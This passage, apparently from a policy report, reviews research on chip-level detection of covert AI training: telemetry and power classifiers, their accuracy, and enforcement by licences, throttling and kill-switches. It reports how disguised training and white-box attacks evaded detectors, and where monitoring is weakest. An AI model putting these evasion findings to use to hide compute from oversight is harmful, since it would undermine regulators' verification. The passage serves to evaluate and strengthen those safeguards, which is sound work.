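Processor designers have worked on a similar problem, malware detection, for over a decade. In 2013, *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* used performance counters to detect some mobile malware with nearly 90% accuracy and 3% false positives. It also proposed hardware support for running the detector securely and updating it without letting an attacker subvert it, which an AI chip's classifier would also need.

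In *Malware-aware processors* (2015), Ozsoy, Donovick and colleagues built a malware detector into a processor design and prepared it to run on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The detector was always on and determined which programs a slower but more accurate software check should examine first. Anthropic now uses its probe in much the same way with a text classifier.

This research also measured the hardware requirements of different classifiers. *Analyzing Hardware Based Malware Detectors* (Patel, Sasan and Homayoun, 2017) implemented eleven of them on an FPGA.

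| Classifier | Time per decision | Logic elements | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 302 cycles (about 3 microseconds) | 36,252 | 1.03 W |
| Decision tree | 9 cycles | 1,801 | 0.44 W |
| Single rule on one counter | 1 cycle | 1,258 | 0.32 W |

The single rule was still right more than 80% of the time, while the neural network was right close to 90% of the time, so Patel and colleagues considered the gain in accuracy too small for the extra resources the network needed. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports an even larger difference in size, with a neural network taking up about 160 times as much chip area as a decision tree.

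Those comparisons matter less for AI chips. The malware detectors needed dedicated circuits because some malware finishes its work within microseconds. Even the slowest of Patel and colleagues' software versions took less than a millisecond, which was too slow for such malware but would be fast enough for a training run that lasts weeks. A microcontroller can reuse one multiplier for every weight, so a larger network mainly needs more memory and time.

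KAUST's *Hardware-based Malware Detectors Actually Work* (2022) traces hardware-assisted detection from university research, through a US government programme to protect power grids, to the Intel processors in ordinary computers. Intel's Threat Detection Technology applies machine learning to processor telemetry, and Intel cites a study in which it detected 93% of leading ransomware variants. It can also detect cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency, by recognising the repeated mathematical operations. Microsoft turns this detector on by default with Defender, its antivirus program. Cryptojacking detection is probably the closest commercial parallel to spotting a training run, although here the computer's owner wants the detector to work.

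Performance counters have also drawn criticism as security evidence. A processor can track more than a hundred kinds of event but only a few at once. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at four on Intel processors and six on AMD's. Its neural network was about 82% accurate with sixteen counters and 77% with two, on data where guessing would score 50%. Collecting sixteen requires running the same program several times, which is impossible when the aim is to detect the program while it is running.

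Their review of earlier research describes other problems. Some researchers tested detectors on programs that were also in the training data, which made the results look better than they would be in use. Standard counters may be too coarse to tell individual applications apart. One detector raised false alarms over legitimate software that computed heavily.

The limit on simultaneous counters does not affect Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, since all nine of its signals are always available. Coarse counters are also less of a problem for detecting training than for detecting malware, because training differs from inference in its arithmetic, while malware may differ from legitimate software mainly in purpose. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together, so that no run appeared in both the classifier's training and test data.

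Larger detectors are also becoming practical in hardware. *ESL-former* (2026) adapts a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to detect malware on an FPGA.

### A language model that reads the logs

For complicated cases, the flexHEG report proposes a much larger checker, a language model that reads kernel logs and usage statistics. A fixed classifier produces a score from patterns in its training data, while a language model could also compare different kinds of evidence, such as whether the logged kernels fit the power readings and the operator's description of the job. The model could run on the accelerator under inspection or on separate secure hardware. Running it locally would reassure the developer that no confidential details were leaving the site.

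This would need much more than a microcontroller. The flexHEG report suggests that a guarantee processor should have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100, so that it could recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 processing units. The same fraction of an H100 would be about 10 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a four-billion-parameter model could in principle process about 1,300 tokens a second, if the processor also had several gigabytes of fast memory.

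The language model would not keep up with a complete log. If a GPU ran 5,000 kernels a second and each log entry took ten tokens, the log would grow by 50,000 tokens a second. The model would have to read summaries or samples, or only the periods that a classifier that needed less compute had flagged.

The device could keep old logs, so the classifier would not have to read everything immediately, and a later, more capable model could go through them again. An operator who wanted to stay undetected would then have to worry about every future version of the classifier as well as the current one. This would do little to deter an operator willing to break the rules openly.

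No measurements yet support the proposal. The flexHEG report calls for building a dataset of compliant and non-compliant workloads and trying to fool the resulting checkers. A language model would also be harder to vet than a small network. Its verdict could change with the wording of its instructions or the logs, and the operator writes some of the code and descriptions it would read.

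## How accurately workloads have been classified

Researchers have tested small classifiers, by contrast, on thousands of recordings. Nearly all the evidence on distinguishing training from inference comes from two 2026 studies. One used readings from the GPU's own counters, and the other used a probe on its power cables. Both reported accuracy of 97% to 98%, based on short recordings of at most eight GPUs at a time. Both also found a way to disguise workloads that sharply reduced detection.

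### Earlier results from a supercomputer

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published telemetry from 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer and invited others to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was running. The data came from seven GPU sensors for power, temperature, memory and utilisation. Their own best model, a random forest, was right 93% of the time when given a minute of readings from the middle of a job. When given the first minute instead, none of their models exceeded about 83%, possibly because jobs look alike while they are loading data.

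Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, raised accuracy above 95% by summarising each job from start to finish. That figure may be too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 series of readings, and Weiss and colleagues do not mention keeping all the series from one job together when they divided the data into training and test sets. If they did not, the classifier was tested on near-copies of its training data.

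The 95% result shows that telemetry carries a lot of information, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, cited it as a sign that these companies could classify their customers' workloads. But nobody was trying to fool the classifiers, and every job in the collection was a training job, so the classifiers were learning to tell one network from another.

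### Two studies from 2026

Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs were much more varied. The 867 training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights spread over eight GPUs, and 421 of them were disguised. Another 352 were inference, including speech recognition, image generation and language models with up to 671 billion weights. The remaining 185 were mostly scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The runs used nine GPU models, including a laptop chip, two gaming cards and the B200, a recent data-centre GPU.

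The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall and caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall). It also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows, which could produce many false alarms in a data centre where training is rare.

Rahman and Tajdari present these numbers as a baseline without disguised workloads, but they calculated them from 1,396 of their 1,404 runs, so the numbers must include disguised runs. All the disguised runs were training, so every false positive was an undisguised workload. Yet the same paper reports 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised workloads, and Rahman and Tajdari do not reconcile the two results. One plausible explanation is that learning to recognize disguised training made the classifier more likely to mistake real inference for training. This would matter to a regulator, because each improvement in catching disguised training would then also cause more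 honest operators to be flagged. Comparing the false positive rate before and after the classifier learned about disguises would show whether this explanation is right.

The results also depend on the readings being genuine. Monfared and colleagues study the case where neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted, and look for timing and memory measurements that still reflect real activity.

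The second study is Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which used the current probe described earlier. All its recordings come from one H200, another of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp took 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and recorded each one ten times doing inference and ten times doing each of three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads ten times each, for a total of 930 five-second recordings. They reloaded the model before each recording so that the workload could not be identified from traces of the previous job.

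Their classifier had to choose among training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.955. The F1 score for a class combines precision *P*, the share of recordings given that label that deserve it, with recall *R*, the share of the class that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three classes' F1 scores, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Training made up 510 of the 930 recordings, so a classifier that labeled every recording "training" would be right 54.8% of the time. But its F1 would be about 0.71 for training and zero for the other two classes, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.24.

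### What the classifier had seen before

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy on held-out data, which they keep from it until the test. Their choice of held-out data determines what the test can show.

| Held out | What the test asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | Can it recognise another run of a familiar workload? | 98.2% (Rahman and Tajdari, whole collection) |
| A workload | Can it cope with an unfamiliar program? | 97.6% on average, without disguises (same study) |
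| A GPU model | Can it cope with an unfamiliar chip? | 100% on eight models, at least 99.4% on the ninth (same study) |
| A language model | Can it cope with an unfamiliar AI model? | 97%, choosing among three classes (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
| A family of disguises | Can it see through a new trick? | 95.2% on average, or 92.2% including attackers who had studied an earlier classifier (Rahman and Tajdari) |

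Unfamiliar chips were easier to handle than unfamiliar programs. On the laptop GPU, a classifier trained only on data from that GPU scored 95.1%, while one trained on data from the other eight GPU models, and none from the laptop, scored 100%. The second classifier had far more training data, though, and many of the same programs had presumably run on the other chips. The test mostly shows that a given job looks much the same from one Nvidia GPU to the next.

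A regulator could still train one classifier in a laboratory and install it on chips that nobody had sampled, but the laboratory would need a good range of hardware. Classifiers trained on a single data-centre GPU were more than 90% accurate on other data-centre GPUs, but those trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre hardware, with accuracy below 50%.

The test on an unfamiliar program is probably easier than it sounds. The inference workloads included several sizes of the same language model, so the training data may have contained a workload very similar to the held-out one. Gargiulo and Kulp were stricter in one way, since they held out all the recordings of a language model at once. But the held-out model did the same four jobs as the others, with texts of the same length and usually the same settings.

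Neither study tested its classifier on a data centre entirely absent from the training data. A regulator's device would have to work in such data centres as soon as it was deployed, each with its own software, customers and maintenance habits.

### Training in disguise

Rahman and Tajdari attacked and repaired their own classifier over five rounds. In each round, they wrote disguises that targeted its weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of those disguises. They ended with 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught 100% of the training workloads that used a family it had been trained on. To estimate how well it would detect a new kind of disguise, they left one family at a time out of its training data and tested it on that family.

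| Round | Share caught by a classifier that had never seen a disguise | Share caught by the classifier from the previous round | Share caught after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, attacker knows the previous classifier | Not measured | 6–100% | 43–87% |

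A classifier trained only on honest workloads cannot be relied on against a determined cheat, since one disguise in the second round escaped it completely. Training on some disguises greatly improves detection of others. A classifier trained this way caught an average of 95.2% of workloads across the 18 families of disguise that did not rely on inside knowledge of it.

The average gives equal weight to all 18 families of disguise, but an operator trying to hide a workload would not choose among them at random. The most effective family evaded the classifier about 41% of the time, and two others evaded it 20% and 13% of the time. All the weak results were on single GPUs. They matter little for a rule about frontier models but more for a rule about fine-tuning, because a small fine-tuning job can fit on one GPU.

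The held-out families were also not entirely new to the classifier, because Rahman and Tajdari had added some of its features in response to particular attacks. When they later left one of those attacks out of the training data, the classifier still had the feature they had designed to catch it. A regulator facing a new attack devised by someone else would not have a feature designed for it.

In the fifth round, the attacker could study the inner workings of the round-four classifier (a white-box attack), and up to 94% of the training then escaped detection by that classifier. The 43–87% detection rate in the table is better for the defender, but it is for a newer classifier that the attacker had not studied. This classifier was trained on one of two families of white-box attack and tested on the other. It caught 87% of disguised full fine-tuning and 43% of disguised LoRA, though the LoRA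 figure is based on only three variants.

Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replies that no theft would be necessary, because rival states would insist on inspecting the classifier before accepting it. If they could also inspect every new version, the column for the previous classifier, where detection fell as low as 6%, would be a more realistic guide than 43–87%.

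Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on each of their 17 language models and made another 680 recordings. Their results follow the same pattern.

| Disguise | No disguises in training | Other three disguises in training | This disguise in training, but not this language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Third | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
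| Fourth (a form of LoRA) | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Fourth, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The 48–88% for LoRA and the similar 43–87% from the other study measure different things. Rahman and Tajdari's range runs from the result for one family of attacks to the result for another. Gargiulo and Kulp's is a 95% confidence interval for a single disguise, and it is wide because 17 language models is a small sample. The last column is more encouraging. After seeing the LoRA disguise on other models, the classifier usually recognised it on a new one, so an unfamiliar disguise reduced accuracy more than an unfamiliar model did. A device in the field would need regular updates as inspectors found new disguises.

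The added rule looks for the brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. The classifier computes its features over the full five seconds, so such a short dip barely changes them. If the classifier labels a recording as inference but the rule finds a dip of the right depth and frequency, the rule changes the label to training. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that no honest recording in their collection would change label, which guaranteed zero extra false alarms on that collection. When they set it using some of the honest recordings and tested it on the rest, false alarms rose somewhat. They also designed the rule after seeing the disguise it catches, so the 98% result is little evidence of how well it would catch a new one.

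Gargiulo and Kulp think that workloads are substantially harder to hide from the fast probe than from slow counters. They may be right, but the two studies used different chips, models and disguises, and Gargiulo and Kulp do not report letting an attacker study their classifier. They also misquote the first study's average accuracy across disguises as 98.2%, which is its accuracy on the whole collection. The correct average is 92.2%. A fair comparison would record the same disguised runs with both instruments at once.

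### What hiding costs

Disguising training slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown on four of their models by comparing how many tokens of real training the GPU processed per second with the rate for ordinary full fine-tuning. The rate fell by 28% to 69%, so a three-month job would take between just over four months and nearly ten. An operator could instead keep to the original schedule by using 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, if the work divided perfectly among them.

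Disguises that reduced speed more did not reliably hide the workload better. The first disguise reduced speed by 28% to 56%, depending on the model, and the classifier caught it every time. The LoRA disguise hid the workload best. It also reduced speed the most on three of the four models, by 62% to 69%, but by only 34% on the fourth. The LoRA figures understate the slowdown because they are measured against full fine-tuning, which is normally much slower than undisguised LoRA.

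Rahman and Tajdari expect such slowdowns to make hiding uneconomic at frontier scale, although they did not measure them. They are probably right about a company racing its competitors, but the LessWrong post points out that someone preparing for catastrophic misuse may be willing to pay and to wait. The slowdown is also proportional, so it matters most for the largest runs. Tripling the running time would add six months to a three-month run but would only extend an afternoon's fine-tuning to the next morning.

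### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

Both studies tested workloads far smaller than the frontier training runs a regulator would worry about. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than one server, and their runs lasted less than three minutes on average. A frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, with pauses to save progress and replace broken hardware.

Training is probably easier to detect on many chips than on one. Chips training together alternate between calculating and waiting while they exchange results, so their power rises and falls in step about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that this rhythm changed the power of a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, by only about 0.4%. In published measurements of large systems, power dropped by around 30%. Single-GPU tests may therefore be the hardest version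 of the problem, which is consistent with Rahman and Tajdari's near-perfect results on several GPUs.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre with one power meter where the electricity enters. Their detector searches the meter's readings for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second and tracks it as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. A slow chip or a hot room can change the pace of a real run, and a method that assumed a fixed frequency quickly lost the signal. When training runs were not disguised, the new detector caught at least 96% of them from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two readings a second were enough, provided that each reading averaged the power over no more than half a second.

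Of the eight disguises tested, the most effective hid 73% of five-minute windows without slowing the hardware, though the model learned less from each token. In an experiment, a very small language model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

A verifier can check many windows from a real run, but windows from the same run resemble each other, so a disguise that works in one will probably work in others. If each window instead had an independent 27% chance of detection, an hour's worth would almost always include at least one alarm. Honest facilities set off occasional alarms too, so one alarm proves little. Kimpson and colleagues used a test that accumulates evidence from window to window while keeping the chance of falsely accusing an honest facility at about one in a thousand. It flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour and 87% within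 a day. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, watching for longer would not have helped.

The simulation's obvious weakness is that it used no data from a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based the training workloads on published measurements, but they built the inference workloads themselves and have not checked them against recordings. Their detector also looks for a periodic pattern rather than for training itself, and large batches of inference or a GPU's power-management circuits can produce a similar pattern. A classifier inside the chip would have other readings to use, which a meter at the data centre's entrance would not.

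The real experiments also tested inference less convincingly than training. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a server handling requests from many users at once, which is how most commercial inference works. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the models processed text but never generated any. This could matter for the added rule, because memory speed limits generating replies as well as updating weights. A busy chatbot that alternates between processing prompts and generating replies might produce dips that resemble weight updates. No recording in the collection can be used to check this, so the false positive rate in a commercial data centre is largely unknown.

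Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads have similar gaps. Most were single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, whereas a real scientific program mixes many operations. All the tests also ran on Nvidia hardware. Google, Amazon and Huawei make AI chips with different designs and counters, so researchers would have to repeat the work on each.

Even a perfect score in either study would not show that a classifier can tell harmful training from harmless training, because the labels do not separate the two. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the study says that rules of this kind would not restrict physics simulations, graphics or the running of finished models. For such an agreement, whether a chip is training a model is nearly the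 right question.

The labels also don't show how much training took place, which is what a compute limit depends on. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this problem for power readings taken outside the chip, asking how much undeclared work an operator could run alongside declared work without the total energy use looking wrong. The energy an operation uses varies with the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, so the same amount of energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing.

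In the worst case, hidden work on A100s equaled 116% of what the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a less precise, faster format. It is a deliberately cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid at least 41%. Giving the verifier more authority, including the right to rerun declared work under known conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would still allow as much hidden work as 5,900 of them could do at full speed.

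## How a score becomes a block, and what the block does

Someone has to decide how much evidence justifies each action before a device can act on its classifier's scores. That decision depends heavily on how rare breaches are. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier correctly flagged 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. Suppose one window in 1,000 comes from prohibited training. Out of a million windows, the classifier would flag 989 of the 1,000 prohibited ones and about 30,600 of the 999,000 permitted ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

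In a data centre with 100,000 chips that all comply with the rules, a classifier judging each chip every fifteen seconds would examine 24 million windows an hour and flag about 734,000. On average, each chip would be falsely flagged once every eight minutes. If the errors were random and equally likely on every chip, a device that shut a chip down at its first flag would stop 99.9% of the chips within an hour.

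### Waiting for more flags

One remedy is to wait for several flags. A training window is about 32 times as likely as a non-training window to produce a flag (98.9% divided by 3.06%), so a flag multiplies the odds of training by 32. Odds of 1 to 999 become 32 to 999, which is the 3% probability given above. If errors in different windows were independent, a second flag would raise the probability to 51% and a third to 97%.

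The errors are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive windows overlap and a chip tends to do the same job for hours. Whatever made the job resemble training in one window will probably still be there in the next. The table compares independent errors with a made-up case of clustered errors, in which 2% of the 100,000 compliant chips run a job that the classifier flags nine times out of ten. The other chips have an error rate of about 1.3%, which keeps the overall rate at 3.06%.

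| Flags in a row before the device acts | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 734,000 | 734,000 |
| 2 | 22,500 | 393,000 |
| 3 | 690 | 350,000 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 283,000 |

Five flags in a row would almost certainly mean a breach if errors were independent, but with the clustered errors the probability would be only 7% or 8%, and the device would keep flagging the same 2,000 chips.

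Rahman and Tajdari give one false positive rate for all workloads together, so how much the false positives cluster is unknown. However, in their last round they added more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre GPUs, using models similar in size to those in the disguised training. This suggests that the classifier had the most trouble telling such inference apart from training. This inference is also one of the most common jobs in a commercial data centre, where thousands of chips may be serving the same model, and an error about that model would affect all of them at once.

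However, clustered errors are easier to correct than scattered random ones. If an inspector confirms that one of the flagged chips is running a permitted job, that probably explains the flags on the others, and the inspector can add recordings of the job to the classifier's training data.

A rule that requires consecutive flags can also miss short bursts of training. In the extreme case of reinforcement learning described earlier, a ten-second weight update came about once every seven minutes. At most three overlapping windows could include any part of it, so a device that required five flags in a row would probably never act. Counting flags over an hour would work better. A compliant chip would get about seven false flags if errors were evenly spread, while the reinforcement learning chip could get about 30 flags, provided the classifier could recognise an update that filled only part of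 a window.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold for stopping a chip follows from what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *p* be the probability that the work is prohibited, *M* the cost of missing a breach and *F* the cost of a false stop. Leaving the chip alone costs *pM* on average, because the work is prohibited with probability *p*. Stopping it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

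*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold for a stop is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false stop, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. A single flag, with its 3% chance of being right, would justify a stop only if a miss were at least 31 times as bad as a false stop.

The formula needs the probability for the specific data centre, not the classifier's raw score. A score of 0.9 calibrated on Rahman and Tajdari's data would correspond to a true probability of about 0.6% in a data centre where one window in 1,000 was training. A true probability of 50% would require a score above 0.999. Their 1,404 runs are too few to show whether scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to different probabilities, so fine adjustments to the threshold can't replace further evidence.

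Missing one window also matters much less than missing a training run. If the run lasts for weeks, the classifier has thousands more chances to detect it, so waiting for better evidence does little harm.

A false stop on one chip may disrupt much more than that chip, because chips working on a large job wait for one another. Suppose 1,000 chips are running a permitted simulation together and each has a 0.1% chance per day of a false stop. If those stops were independent, the job would have a 63% chance of being interrupted each day. A regulator who assumed that a false stop idles only one chip would set the threshold far too low.

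The device can also do something milder than stopping the chip. The same reasoning then applies to each increase in severity. The device should move from a milder response to a harsher one when *p* exceeds *ΔF* / (*ΔF* + *ΔM*), where *ΔF* is the additional harm to permitted work and *ΔM* is the additional harm that the harsher response prevents if the work is prohibited. With invented costs, the results might look like this:

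| Response | Cost if the work is permitted | Cost if it is prohibited | Best when the probability of a breach is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | Below 0.25% |
| Alert an inspector | 1 | 600 | 0.25% to 6% |
| Slow the chip | 20 | 300 | 6% to 62% |
| Stop the chip | 500 | 0 | Above 62% |

Under these costs and the earlier base rate, one flag would lead to an alert, two independent flags to a slowdown and three to a stop.

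Processor designers have made an error-prone detector useful by having it trigger a response that only slows programs down. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) deals with attacks that steal secrets while a processor is running ahead on a guess about what a program will do next. Defences against these attacks slow every program, with an overhead of 27% for one called InvisiSpec and 74% for another called fencing. The paper's on-chip detector turns a defence on only when it detects an attack, which cut those overheads to 1.26% and about 3.5%.

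The detector gave four false alarms per million instructions, which is about 12,000 every second on a processor executing three billion instructions a second. That is too many for a detector that shuts programs down. This one is usable because a false alarm only causes some slowdown while the defence is on.

### Alerts and expiring licences

The mildest response is an alert, a signed report to the verifier that leaves the work running. The device could also keep more detailed records or run a larger classifier after a flag, neither of which would burden an honest operator much. Alerts alone protect against a breach only if someone can investigate before the job finishes, and nobody could individually investigate 734,000 alerts an hour.

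An operator could keep the alert from reaching anyone by disconnecting the chip. The verifier would therefore need regular reports from every chip, including those that have detected no prohibited use, and would have to treat a missing report as a reason to investigate.

If the operator refuses an investigation, the verifier can decline to renew the chip's licence. CNAS proposed operating licences partly for cases where a chip's user refuses to take part in a legally required check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how existing chips might enforce such a licence after a firmware update. The licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. The regulator signs it with a private key.

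When the chip starts, it checks the licence's signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip and has a higher serial number than any the chip has used before. It then records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time. His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just over eight days at 1.4 gigahertz. A regulator who decided to stop a chip just after renewing its licence would have to wait about eight days, or longer if the operator had saved spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

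Shorter licences would stop a chip sooner, but they would also fill up the record it must keep of used licences faster. Petrie proposes keeping this record in write-once memory, and estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits of it. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last over two years with eight-day licences but only about four days with hourly ones. Alternatively, the chip could create a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This would remove the need to record old licences, but the chip would need a way to contact the regulator whenever it restarted.

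Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could produce a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. The design is simple partly because it doesn't have to recognise workloads. Adding a classifier would make it more complex, unless the classifier only sent reports and the regulator still decided on renewal.

Licences could also set limits less drastic than a full stop. Ansari cites an analysis by the think tank RAND which found that, with some additional logic, the H100's existing counters could enforce maximum values set by a licence. For instance, a cap on traffic between chips could allow inference on small groups of chips while making large training runs impractical. Such a cap would need no probability score, but it would affect every job that exceeded it, whatever the job's purpose.

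### Slowing the chip down

Throttling takes effect much sooner than an expired licence and does less damage than a shutdown. To find ways to throttle a chip, Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 running the matrix multiplications and attention calculations of language models. They restricted ten resources one at a time, usually to an eighth of their normal level, and chose four restrictions that seemed effective and easy to build.

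Three of the four affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all the chip's cores share. The other affects shared memory, a smaller and faster store inside each core. The table gives the drop in speed under the most severe restriction, first for prefill and then for decode. A model processes the prompt during prefill and generates the reply during decode. Flip-flops are circuits that store one bit each, and their number indicates how much hardware the control would add.

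| Restriction | Drop in prefill speed | Drop in decode speed | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer wait for L2 data | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer L2 responses | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% | 0 |

An 80% drop in speed means a job takes five times as long. Prefill and decode react differently because they use memory differently. Prefill reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache makes the chip fetch that data from main memory repeatedly. Prefill can tolerate memory delays, though, because it has enough calculations in progress to keep the cores busy while they wait for data. Decode does little arithmetic on each piece of data and has no other calculations to run during the wait, so a delay slows it directly.

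All four controls reuse familiar circuits. A mask shrinks the cache by keeping new data out of some of its slots, and a counter reduces the response rate by releasing at most one response every few cycles. The device can change any of these settings in a single clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. In the prefill tests, it settled within about 5,000 cycles of the shared-memory restriction, 5,000 to 7,000 cycles of the response limit, and 80,000 cycles of the reduction in cache size. The cache reduction takes longest because old data stays in the masked slots until the chip replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani's paper mistakenly gives 50 milliseconds.

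Slowing the chip's clocks would be simpler, since GPUs already adjust them to save power. Cutting the clock of the network that connects the cores to the cache reduced prefill speed by 87% and decode speed by 59%. Ma and Forzani rejected this option because it would also slow other kinds of work. They tested their four memory controls on six non-AI sample programs from Nvidia, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs much less than they slowed language models, but the shared-memory control substantially slowed one physics-style calculation. Disabling some of the cores slowed nearly everything. Six programs is a small test, but the results suggest that a false alarm about a scientific simulation could be fairly harmless.

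Mistaking inference for training would be more serious. Ma and Forzani didn't simulate training, but it consists largely of big matrix multiplications like those in prefill, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too. If so, a device could respond to suspected covert training by shrinking the cache. If the workload were actually a legitimate chatbot, it would generate replies at almost the same speed but might take up to five times as long to process each prompt. The controls separate language models from other software much better than they separate training from inference.

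The device would also have to choose the right control. When Ma and Forzani varied the amount of work processed at once, delaying the cache was effective for small batches and the other controls were effective for large ones, with the crossover at roughly 500 to 1,000 matrix rows. A server that combines prompts and replies could fall on either side. Restricting two resources together might cover both cases, but most pairs slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest, since one bottleneck tends to hide another. A few pairs, such as shrinking the cache while slowing main memory, slowed it more.

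The benefit of throttling depends on how long it takes to investigate a flagged job. If throttling slows a training run by 80% during a week-long inquiry, the run makes 1.4 days of progress instead of seven. A legitimate job loses the other 5.6 days, which is nearly as bad as a complete stop. Halving the speed would reduce that loss to 3.5 days, but it would also let a prohibited run make 3.5 days of progress. Throttling is therefore mainly useful for services that can tolerate being slow but not being unavailable. For training, it mostly trades less delay to legitimate jobs for more progress by prohibited ones, and an operator with spare chips could make up for the lost speed by using more of them.

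### Stopping it altogether

Shutdown is the response that causes the most harm if the classifier is wrong, and the one that an operator who wants to keep training has the most reason to disable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the switch across the chip in thousands of small, independent security blocks. Each block controls a minor but essential part of the chip's ordinary work. For example, a block might use the first bit of a data packet's address to route the packet left or right. A chip with many faulty routes would produce useless results, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

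Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Design and administration would be bigger burdens. Chipmakers would have to fit the blocks into the layout of a new chip, since they cannot add them to existing ones. If a million chips each had 1,000 blocks, and each block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

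Petrie's blocks check licences but don't examine workloads. The authority could connect them to a classifier by withholding licences from chips with suspicious reports. Petrie also suggests that future licences could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads. In either case, the chip would keep running until its allowance ran out, so a block could take effect no sooner than the licensing schedule allowed.

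A direct command could stop the chip immediately. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis by one of the engineers behind the throttling study, presents a module that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted outside monitor sends it a signed 64-byte message. The module checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and keeps a counter so that it can reject copies of old messages. Forzani wrote the module as a circuit design for two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and verified that it accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and switched correctly between states. Authentication took about 1,376 cycles, just under a microsecond at the A100's clock speed, and the module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

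Forzani's monitor is outside the chip, but a classifier in a secure enclave could send the same command if it had the key. The whole process, from measurement to action, would then run without human involvement, and false alarms would also trigger the microsecond response.

### When a part fails

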